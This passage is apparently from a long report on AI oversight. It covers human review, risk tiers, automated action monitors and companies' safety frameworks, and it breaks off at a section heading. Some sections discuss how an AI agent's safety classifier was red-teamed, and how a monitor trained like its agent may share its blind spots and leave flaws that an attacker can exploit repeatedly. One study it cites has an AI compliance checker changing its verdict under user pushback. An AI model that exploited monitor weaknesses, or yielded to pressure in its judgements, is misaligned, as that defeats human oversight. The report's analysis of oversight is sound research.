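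The best reply to this view is that its conditions make it hard to disprove. A defender can blame any failure on a lack of time, training or authority, and will usually be partly right. Gaube and colleagues admit that productivity targets often reward people for accepting AI output quickly. If most companies will never meet the conditions, checks that depend on them won't help much. Defenders could answer by stating in advance how much time, training and authority a reviewer needs, and then testing reviewers who have them.

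Layering also gets harder as systems act faster. The Dagstuhl group concedes that real-time oversight may not be feasible when several AI agents interact, and that companies may have to limit in advance what such systems can do.

### Human review gives false assurance

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks more resources would not solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he concludes from the research that people cannot protect against errors, bias or inflexible rules in the way oversight policies expect. He also argues that the policies do harm because officials believe in them. Knowing that a person will be checking, an agency adopts a flawed algorithm it would otherwise hesitate to use. When the algorithm hurts someone, the policies also make it easier for the vendor and the policymakers to avoid responsibility.

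The second step matters because relying on human review can lead a company to approve a tool it would otherwise reject. Suppose the retailer's policy forbids any hiring system that wrongly rejects more than 1% of applicants. Its CV tool wrongly rejects 4%, but managers approve it because they assume the recruiter will catch three-quarters of those mistakes, bringing the rate down to 1%. If she actually catches a quarter, the rate is 3%. Her review reduces the tool's errors, but the company would not have launched the tool without it.

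The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the person closest to the failure can take the blame even if she had little control over what happened. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems, including the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and how the media covered them.

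The refund reviewer could easily end up in this position. She has two minutes per case and can't switch the chatbot off, but her name is on every approval. If the chatbot pays a fraudster £5,000, the log will contain her approval but not the fact that her manager set the two-minute target.

Elish's idea also applies to AI agents. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory. Passi and Singh quote OpenAI telling users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control". They argue that this control depends on knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing and being able to direct it. Without those, they say, a user has no good way to tell when to press the pause button. They think developers favour such buttons partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a clear account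 of what an agent has done.

Passi and Singh argue that an agent that is nearly always right can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. A few hundred good answers raise people's trust, and serious failures may be too rare to lower it again. The idea is plausible, but their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

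Defenders of human review have a good answer to part of this criticism. Reviewers who fail in their current jobs might succeed in better-designed ones. A check that catches a quarter of errors is also worth having, as long as nobody thinks it catches three-quarters. In the CV example, the company's mistake was to guess the recruiter's detection rate. If it had measured the rate before approving the tool, it would have rejected the tool.

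Anyone who gives this answer concedes a lot, since few companies know their reviewers' detection rates. The answer is also close to Green's proposal that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should publish evidence that their form of oversight works.

The argument about blame is separate from the argument about safety. A company could keep human review and stop blaming its reviewers, but the review might still catch very little. Green writes about governments, whereas a retailer that loses money on bad refunds has its own reasons to notice that review is failing, although this doesn't help applicants whom its CV tool wrongly rejects.

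### Software should do the routine checking

If people are bad at repetitive checking, a company could stop asking them to do it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes this case for Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing and running software. The agent used to ask for the user's approval before many of its actions. Users approved 97% of these requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them for a whole piece of work.

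Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through individual prompts out of habit but do think about plans. The figures alone don't establish this, because plans may be wrong more often than commands. A user who rejects 3% of commands may be paying close attention if the other 97% are harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Testing attention requires showing users commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic did this with paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands.

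Under the new default, a classifier (software that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action before it runs. It is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

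This changes what people focus on. A programmer who answers 200 prompts a day can't think hard about each one, but she can read three plans and a handful of exceptions. The retailer could similarly have software compare every chatbot refund with the order record and the refund policy, so that staff would see only large payments, odd cases and proposed changes to the rules.

Some critics of nominal human review want to divide the work between people and AI in a similar way. Kasneci and Kasneci would automate low-risk actions, require a person who can see the evidence to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification of high-risk ones. They also want a mechanism outside the AI model to authorise actions, so that the model can't approve its own proposals.

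Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. An agent that stops less often can work for longer, and the company promotes the new mode partly by saying that its users get more done. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason to want outsiders to test the monitor.

Passi and Singh come close to asking who checks the monitor when they insist that builders must design audits deliberately and not delegate them to the agent itself. A separate classifier partly meets that demand. But if the monitor and the agent come from the same developer and learned from similar data, they may share blind spots. The monitor would then catch fewer of the agent's failures than if their misses were independent, as happens with human reviewers whose misses overlap.

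A flaw in a monitor is also present in every session at once, whereas ten thousand users will make different mistakes on different days. An attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it repeatedly. Gaube and colleagues note that attackers can target the oversight arrangements themselves.

People who see only the actions a monitor flags can't easily tell what it missed. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor blocks 90 of the harmful ones and nothing else. That leaves 10 harmful actions among the 9,910 it allowed. If staff check 500 of those at random, they will find an average of 0.5 harmful actions. About 60% of such samples will contain none, which could lead the company to conclude wrongly that the monitor had caught everything.

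Automation also has a long-term drawback. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hardest parts and takes away the practice that would prepare them. A refund clerk who no longer sees ordinary refunds may get worse at recognising strange ones.

The best argument for software monitors is that they are easier to test than people. Engineers can run thousands of planted attacks through a monitor in a day, which would exhaust a human reviewer. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, attack the classifier, used those attacks to strengthen it, and then had Apollo test it again with attacks Anthropic had not seen. This is a reasonable way to check a monitor, but it covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harmful,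 and a monitor that perfectly enforces an unfair refund policy will produce unfair results.

### Frameworks are mostly for show

Other critics doubt that companies want to know about problems. Much of their theory comes from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American employers. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left it unclear what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that they responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These showed respect for the law and left managers a good deal of freedom to carry on as before.

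In later work, Edelman argued that judges came to accept such structures as evidence of compliance without closely examining whether they worked, so employers had helped decide what the law meant. Something similar could happen with the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, since nobody yet knows how regulators will judge an overseer's competence and authority. If most companies respond by naming an overseer and providing a two-hour course, inspectors may come to see those steps as what the law requires.

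In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who study organisations, separated companies that adopt a policy and don't follow it from companies that follow it faithfully when it does little for its purpose. A retailer has the first problem if its staff never open the refund queue, and the second if they sign all 1,000 refunds and catch almost nothing. Bromley and Powell thought the second problem was becoming more common as outsiders demanded more evaluation and reporting.

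Commercial pressure gives companies a motive to weaken their safety commitments. On 18 November 2026, the day before the AI developer Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" as it weakened its safety pledges. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), from the Center's own newsletter, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week and reported that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

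The Center's most specific charge, reported in Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026), is that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. The policy sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This was a tiering scheme with a stop rule, much like the ones companies apply to their chatbots, but for far greater dangers.

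Anthropic gave its reasons when it made the change, nine months before the statement. In the new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also presented the revision as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) provides for published risk reports and outside review.

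Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more general defence in October, when the campaigner Nathan Calvin asked why anyone should trust the company. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that Amodei described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company that builds frontier AI responsibly raises the standard for others.

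Anthropic may be right that pausing alone might do little for safety if competitors took its place. But this is also an argument that commercial competition can override a safety rule, as critics say it does. Anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not pause. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

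The episode supports the criticism that these frameworks give way under pressure more than the criticism that they are for show. If the pause rule had been purely symbolic, Anthropic could have left it in place and ignored it, so the company apparently thought the rule might bind it one day. Critics could object to the change only because Anthropic had published the original promise. A retailer that quietly raises its chatbot's refund limit from £50 to £500 doesn't face that scrutiny.

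Other developers have loosened their rules too. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their AI and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. These are signs of pressure, but one person's resignation can't show how often a safety process changed a decision without outsiders hearing of it. A company might also have dropped its ban on military work because its leaders changed their minds about defence.

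Edelman herself didn't think symbolic structures were always empty, and some of them changed how employers behaved. A compliance officer hired for appearances may take the job seriously, keep records and make allies. Bank supervisors hoped for something like this when they asked for validators with enough standing to get models changed.

The view can also become impossible to disprove. If a framework never stops anything, critics call it symbolic, and if it stops a small project, they can say the company gave up little. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. A reasonable test is whether the company has delayed or withdrawn a system it expected to be profitable because of an internal warning, before any regulator or journalist got involved.

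### What evidence would change people's minds

The four groups disagree about whether companies identify their dangerous uses of AI, whether checks catch errors, whether warnings change decisions, and whether harm decreases. Evidence can help to answer these questions, although the groups would interpret the same evidence differently.

Researchers could test whether companies identify dangerous uses by looking up the tiers assigned to systems before they caused serious harm, then comparing the top tier's share of incidents with its share of all uses. If the top tier holds 10% of a company's AI uses and 50% of its serious incidents, the sorting works well. If it holds 50% of both, assigning tiers at random would have worked as well. Defenders of layered checks should lose confidence if most harmful uses were in the low tier or missing from the inventory.

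The view that the frameworks are for show would be weaker if owners regularly accepted high tiers that delayed their own projects. The case for automated monitors would be stronger if systems took harmful actions in uses that had looked safe on paper, because monitors examine actions. It would be weaker if the worst harm came from approved systems doing what their owners intended, such as a CV tool that ranks applicants unfairly through scores that each look ordinary. Green's view is best tested on systems that a company put in a lower tier because a person would be reviewing them. If those systems caused no more harm than others in the same tier, that would weaken the claim that human review gives false assurance.

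Whether checks catch errors is easier to measure, because a company can plant errors and count how many are found. Critics of human review should change their minds if reviewers with normal workloads still catch most planted errors after months in the job. A good result from volunteers in a one-hour experiment would be much weaker evidence. Defenders of layered checks should worry if the errors that get past the reviewer also get past the validator and the auditor, even if the average detection rate is high. The case for automated monitors would weaken if people caught many dangerous actions that the software missed, or if the software did well on old attacks and badly on new ones. Almost any of these results would be compatible with the view that frameworks are symbolic, because a company that is good at catching £60 mistakes may still ignore a warning that would cost it £6 million to act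 on.

The sceptics' view depends much more on whether warnings change decisions. The useful cases are those where staff raised a problem, it reached someone with stop authority (the power to halt a system without the agreement of those who profit from it), and stopping would have been expensive. A run of documented withdrawals in such cases would count heavily against the sceptics. If executives repeatedly understood the warning and launched anyway, that would count against the defenders, since better detection would not have helped. If Elish is right, the company will discipline the reviewer after a failure, but not the people who set her targets. Whether warnings change decisions also matters to advocates of monitors, because an alert doesn't help if nobody acts on it.

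The public record on whether these frameworks work is skewed toward failures. If a company ignores a warning and people get hurt, leaks and lawsuits may expose the internal emails, but if it acts on the warning, there is often no incident to report. Frameworks that work most of the time could therefore leave a public record of, say, ten failures and two successes.

Whether these frameworks reduce harm is the most important question and the hardest to answer. Companies with good frameworks may record more incidents because they look for them. Large companies are more likely to have a framework, and they also have more AI systems that can go wrong. A fairer test would follow similar businesses that adopted the same framework at different times, and count harms using outside records, such as complaints to an ombudsman.

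The four views imply different results from such a test. If layered checks work when companies fund them, harm should fall where reviewers got time and authority but barely change where they got only a new form. If human review gives false assurance, companies that add reviewers may approve riskier systems, and total harm could stay the same or rise. If the argument for monitors is right, companies with good software and a few human reviewers should do at least as well as those that have people approve everything. If the frameworks are for show, companies that adopt one should have about as many complaints afterwards as those still waiting to adopt one.

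## Whether risk tiers catch the uses that go wrong

A company's risk tiers can miss a dangerous AI use in three ways: nobody registers it, the company puts it in too low a tier, or it changes after approval. These failures need different remedies, because better scoring can't help with a chatbot that isn't in the inventory, and a scan for unregistered tools won't show which registered ones are in the wrong tier.

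### Uses that nobody registers

Unregistered uses are hard to count because companies can report only the ones that someone later found, as some did when they told EY about AI agents they had failed to detect. The fullest public record comes from US federal agencies, because the law requires them to publish inventories that a private firm would keep to itself. Like companies, agencies have to find their AI uses and sort them.

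The White House budget office, OMB, runs a yearly inventory of federal AI uses. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies must list their uses, with limited exceptions, and report any waivers from the required safeguards. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 uses a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, were in use or in a pilot (Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

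The inventory could have doubled because agencies adopted more AI or because they got better at listing what they already had. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analysed the data, told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA". NASA's list had grown especially fast. If she is right about better reporting, agencies left some uses off the 2024 list despite a legal duty to include them. A company that relies on voluntary intake forms will probably miss more.

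The inventory's top tier is for "high-impact" uses. OMB's memo M-25-21, from April 2025, defines these as uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They need safeguards such as testing before release and human oversight. FedScoop reports substantial variation in how many high-impact uses agencies disclose. Some of this variation must reflect differences in the agencies' work, since a hospital system for veterans makes more decisions about individuals than NASA does. But "principal basis" also leaves room for judgement, because an agency can say that an official makes the decision and the AI is only one input.

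Even a complete count of high-impact uses and waivers would not reveal uses that an agency had misclassified as ordinary, because an agency needs a waiver only for a use it has already classed as high-impact. If it wrongly leaves a benefits-screening tool out of that class, the tool can lack every safeguard without adding to the number of waivers. To find such mistakes, somebody would have to reclassify a sample of the ordinary uses.

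### Uses placed in too low a tier

In March 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the EU's AI Act, the German group appliedAI used the drafts to sort 106 AI systems by risk (appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, 2024). It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and found it unclear where the other 40% belonged (appliedAI's *AI Act*, 2023), so the true high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%.

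Those figures are out of date because they predate the Act's exemptions for narrow tasks. Most of the systems also came from industry. The appliedAI Institute says the risk class of some systems was unclear because too little was known about them, rather than because of the law itself.

appliedAI Institute has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale under the final Act. Its study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covers 2,451 AI uses taken from the websites of 628 German startups. Five language models voted on the risk tier of each use, and two experts reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 startups, or 11%. Of the rest, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The institute contrasts this with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk.

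The two figures are hard to compare because the Commission counted applications, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest product. The startups averaged about four uses each, so about 6% of all uses would be high-risk if each high-risk startup had one high-risk use, and about 25% if all of its uses were high-risk. The Commission's estimate could therefore still be right.

The models' vote matched the final label for 89.6% of startups, but the reviewers started from the models' answers, so this figure doesn't measure how often independent classifiers agree. The reviewers moved 55 startups out of the high-risk class and none into it. The models may have missed no high-risk startups, or reviewers who saw "low-risk" may not have looked hard for reasons to disagree.

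*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 free tools that help businesses work out their duties under the Act. One tool, a customised version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when the tool ran on GPT-4o. Given the same prompt on GPT-5, it correctly classified the system as high-risk. In another conversation, a checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right that time, but a manager trying to meet a launch date could push just as hard for a wrong answer.

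None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's description was complete or consistent. The tier therefore depends on what the person filling in the form writes, and that person often wants the system approved.

Even employees who answer honestly can have trouble classifying their systems. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff used an online questionnaire to classify their own AI systems. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment, and the answer to that question can determine whether a system is high-risk. The tool offered contact details for an expert, but only six people opened them. In an earlier round with observers present, some participants answered a question about their system's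 purpose by imagining how somebody might misuse it.

Schnitzer and colleagues measured difficulty and confidence but didn't test whether two people would give the same system the same tier. The best hint on that comes from an older study by Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), in which the team classified systems under the draft law. The computer scientists spotted some high-risk cases that nobody else did, and the legal scholar spotted others. A company that leaves tiering to one risk officer will probably miss some high-risk systems of both kinds.

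The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 should help with ordinary cases because they consist largely of explanations and worked examples. The employees in Schnitzer's study opened definitions and examples more often than any other kind of help. The final version of the guidelines is due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The startup study and the employee study both predate the guidelines, so they don't show whether people classifying systems agree more often when they have them.

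### When employers decide whether a rule covers them

Ambiguity does more harm when the person resolving it benefits from a particular answer. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has been a test of this. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year and the results are public (DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*), and it requires them to notify applicants.

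The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it, for example because the employer gives the tool's score more weight than any other factor. Two employers with identical software can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies, and each makes that decision for itself.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell University graduates, and 124 of the employers had no New York vacancies at the time. The other 267 had published 14 of the audits and 12 of the notices.

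These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". Of the 26 firms that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three had stopped using these tools for New York jobs, so the law changed at least one decision.

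The published audits also look suspiciously good. US employers often treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it falls below 80% of the most successful group's. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the audits were below that line. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients have a reason to withhold a bad audit, since it could help an applicant sue for discrimination.

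The New York State Comptroller audited two years of the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 employers' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

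DLA Piper adds that when the department judged possible violations, it did not use the enforcement workbook it had or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

A corporate framework should do better than this, because risk staff confirm the tier that the owner proposes. New York's employers had no such check until the city reviewed them, and the city rarely looked closely. But a second reviewer helps only if she examines the system itself. If she only checks that the owner's form is complete, the owner has in effect chosen the tier.

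### Uses that change after approval

Companies usually set a system's risk tier when somebody proposes it, which is when they know least about it. In the sessions Schnitzer and colleagues observed, people often struggled to assign tiers to unfinished or very broad systems. Even a tier that was reasonable when it was set may be wrong months later.

A small change to a system or its use can move it into a higher risk tier. appliedAI Institute gives the example of software that plans staff shifts, which might be low-risk if it works from the expected number of customers but could easily become high-risk if it starts using the characteristics of individual employees. A manager may see this as a routine improvement to the rota. Similarly, software that predicts when machinery needs maintenance may be low-risk in an ordinary factory but high-risk when a customer installs it on wind turbines, which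 are critical infrastructure.

A supplier can also change a system without the deployer doing anything. The customised ChatGPT that companies were using to set risk tiers gave one answer to a prompt on an older model and a different answer on a newer one. A company that saved the first answer would have had no reason to ask again.

These studies looked at each system once, so they don't show how often a change moves a system into a different tier. A company could find out by comparing a sample of its inventory entries with what the systems now do. If most entries no longer matched, annual reassessment would be too slow.

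### Which outputs reach a reviewer

A correct tier can still give poor protection, because it often requires a person to review uncertain or unusual cases without defining which cases those are. Somebody then has to turn "uncertain" into a rule software can follow. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much can depend on that rule.

Yorke, a researcher at University College London, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She set the task up in eight reasonable ways, such as with or without worked examples, and compared the answers with labels from human coders. Accuracy varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%. She then applied a hypothetical rule that sent an answer to a person for review if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. The share of answers sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0% across the eight versions.

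| | Standard version | Version that reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of answers not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Errors sent for review, out of all errors (calculated from the rows above) | About 239 of 365 | About 6 of 378 |

The last row shows the most that human review could achieve. A perfect reviewer would catch about two-thirds of the errors with the standard version but fewer than 2% with the other, because the rest would never reach her.

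Both versions use the same model for the same job, so a scheme based on purpose, data and people affected would put them in the same tier. An engineer who told the model to reason first, hoping for better answers, could nearly empty the review queue without changing the written rule, and the drop in cases might look like an improvement.

The figures come from one task and one model, and no reviewers took part. Yorke also warns that when the model reasons first, her method may take the confidence score from a point before the final answer, so the score may not describe that answer. The extreme result may therefore be partly a measurement fault, but a company could make the same mistake without noticing. Yorke also read 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that organisations are expected to carry out testing and human oversight but aren't consistently asked to report how their rules select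 cases for review.

Sending a case to a human reviewer only when several versions disagree would not fully solve the problem. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. This rule would have sent none of those questions to a reviewer, though the coders may sometimes have been wrong.

### A chatbot in a low tier

Some uses cause harm even though their risk tier calls for little review. Tao and colleagues place a customer-service chatbot in the EU Act's transparency tier, which requires little more than a notice that it is a machine. In 2022, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia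 held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

Testing the chatbot's answers against the airline's fare rules might have helped the customer, whereas a notice that he was talking to a machine would not have. A company can run such a test on a system in any risk tier.

The case doesn't show that the low tier was wrong, because the loss was small and a scheme that reserves its top tier for toxic leaks and unfair hiring should place this chatbot lower. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people, and few of them will take an airline to a tribunal over C$650.

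### Whether rationing attention is a good enough defence

Defenders of tiers can accept most of this. Tiers exist to ration validators' limited time, and defenders never expected every harmful use to land in the top one. An hour spent reviewing a CV-sorting tool will usually prevent more harm than an hour spent on a spam filter. If a tier is wrong, the company can change it, and the European Commission can likewise revise the EU's list of high-risk uses and its exemptions.

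The argument for rationing is sound, but it doesn't justify leaving the bottom tier alone. Suppose a company has 100 uses in its top tier, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure this year, and 900 in its bottom tier, each with a 0.5% chance. The sorting is excellent, since a top-tier use is ten times as likely to fail. The company should still expect 5 serious failures from the top tier and 4.5 from the bottom tier.

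People also tend to take a low tier as a sign that a system is safe. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's minimal-risk class includes every system the other classes leave out, so a system can be in it without anyone having judged it safe.

This evidence makes the promise to revise tiers harder to accept, because somebody must first learn that a tier is wrong, and low-tier uses get the fewest checks. New York relied on complaints to find such errors, but most of the Comptroller's test calls were misrouted. None of these studies compares the tiers companies assigned with the incidents that followed, so they can't show how well tiers predict harm. But they show that tiers are easiest to get wrong when a use is new or broad, or when its owner would prefer to avoid checks.

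A company can check for tiering mistakes by drawing 50 low-tier uses at random each year and having someone outside the business unit tier them again, based on the running system rather than the original form. If one in ten low-tier uses were in the wrong tier, and the second assessor could recognise the mistakes, the chance of finding none would be about 0.5%. At two hours per use, the exercise would take only 100 hours a year. It would not find uses missing from the inventory.

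## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Few companies know what share of AI errors their reviewers catch. Researchers have measured this by giving people AI output with known errors, and accidents or trials at a few workplaces have provided similar tests. Some reviewers caught four in five errors, while others spent hours checking and were no more accurate than if they had accepted all of the AI's output.

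### Errors that reviewers could see

Errors are easiest to catch when the right answer is in front of the reviewer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which should have received an 8, and the rest saw one with a single right answer, which should have received a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the 5 and others that an AI had, and asked each teacher what grade the work deserved.

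A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off the fair grade. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if they thought a colleague had set it, and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the error by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, with a plausible range of about 8% to 36%. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

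The teachers corrected little of the error under either label, which matters more than the difference between the labels. Nearly half of the harsh error remained even when it was attributed to a colleague, and more than 60% of the generous error remained under either label. Some of this may be honest disagreement about what the work deserved, but the teachers were professionals who had only one exercise to check, with the answers already marked.

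In *AI blind spot*, an article from Monash Business School, one of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, calls it "counterintuitive and concerning" that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to the harsh AI. The effect was clear in those groups but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. However, some of the ranges overlap, according to the paper, so the contrast between groups is less certain than the effect itself. The teachers deferred despite a general distrust of AI. When asked afterwards, they were on average slightly unwilling to let it grade at all.

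*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a harder task, although the screen still showed everything they needed to solve it. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to accept or reject it. The researchers had actually written the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

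| Type of error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules on what counts | 31% |

Every screen listed the rules at the bottom, including one that a figure must cover the whole company. Deciding by coin toss would have caught half of the rule-breaking figures, but it would also have rejected half of the correct ones. Only four of the seven tables that the researchers scored contained an error, so each rate is based on very few tables, and the 31% may partly reflect one confusing table.

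If similar rates held for the refund chatbot, reviewers would catch most wrong amounts but miss most misreadings of the refund policy. Suppose the month's 40 wrong refunds were split evenly between these two errors. Reviewers would catch about 23 of them. If a better model then stopped getting amounts wrong, leaving only misreadings, the detection rate would fall from over half to under a third, even if reviewers were just as careful.

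Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. They present this as a drawback of adding effort, but overall accuracy was 68% for people who had to type and 66% for people who only had to click, and the gap disappeared after statistical adjustment. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures without making them worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones.

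A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though the prize may have been too small to motivate anyone. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who disliked AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

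### Errors that take research to find

Reviewers often have to research the answer. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 British freelancers to check answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Each freelancer got 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read the AI's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching it online, and gave a final opinion.

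GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and the freelancers' final answers were correct 74% of the time. About 16 hours of research per person therefore made them no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread. Half of the freelancers also received questions GPT-4 had written to help people test its answers. This group scored 73%, which was not significantly different. Experts thought only 39% of the questions GPT-4 wrote about its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

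When the AI was wrong, doing their own research made people more confident in its answer. Their confidence rose less than when the AI was right, so the research had some value, but they still did no better than if they had simply agreed with the AI. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer.

These judges were laypeople checking specialist work, and Recchia and colleagues say that experts might show less of this bias. But companies also ask employees to check work outside their expertise. For example, an office manager at a small firm who is asked to approve an AI's summary of a lease may not know what the summary should include.

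In 2022, a team led by Samuel Bowman found that people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues also went back to the transcripts and found that, on factual questions, people did best when they exchanged the fewest messages with the model. Participants may have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. That strategy produces good scores without anybody detecting an error, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person does.

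### Whether overseers stop a biased AI

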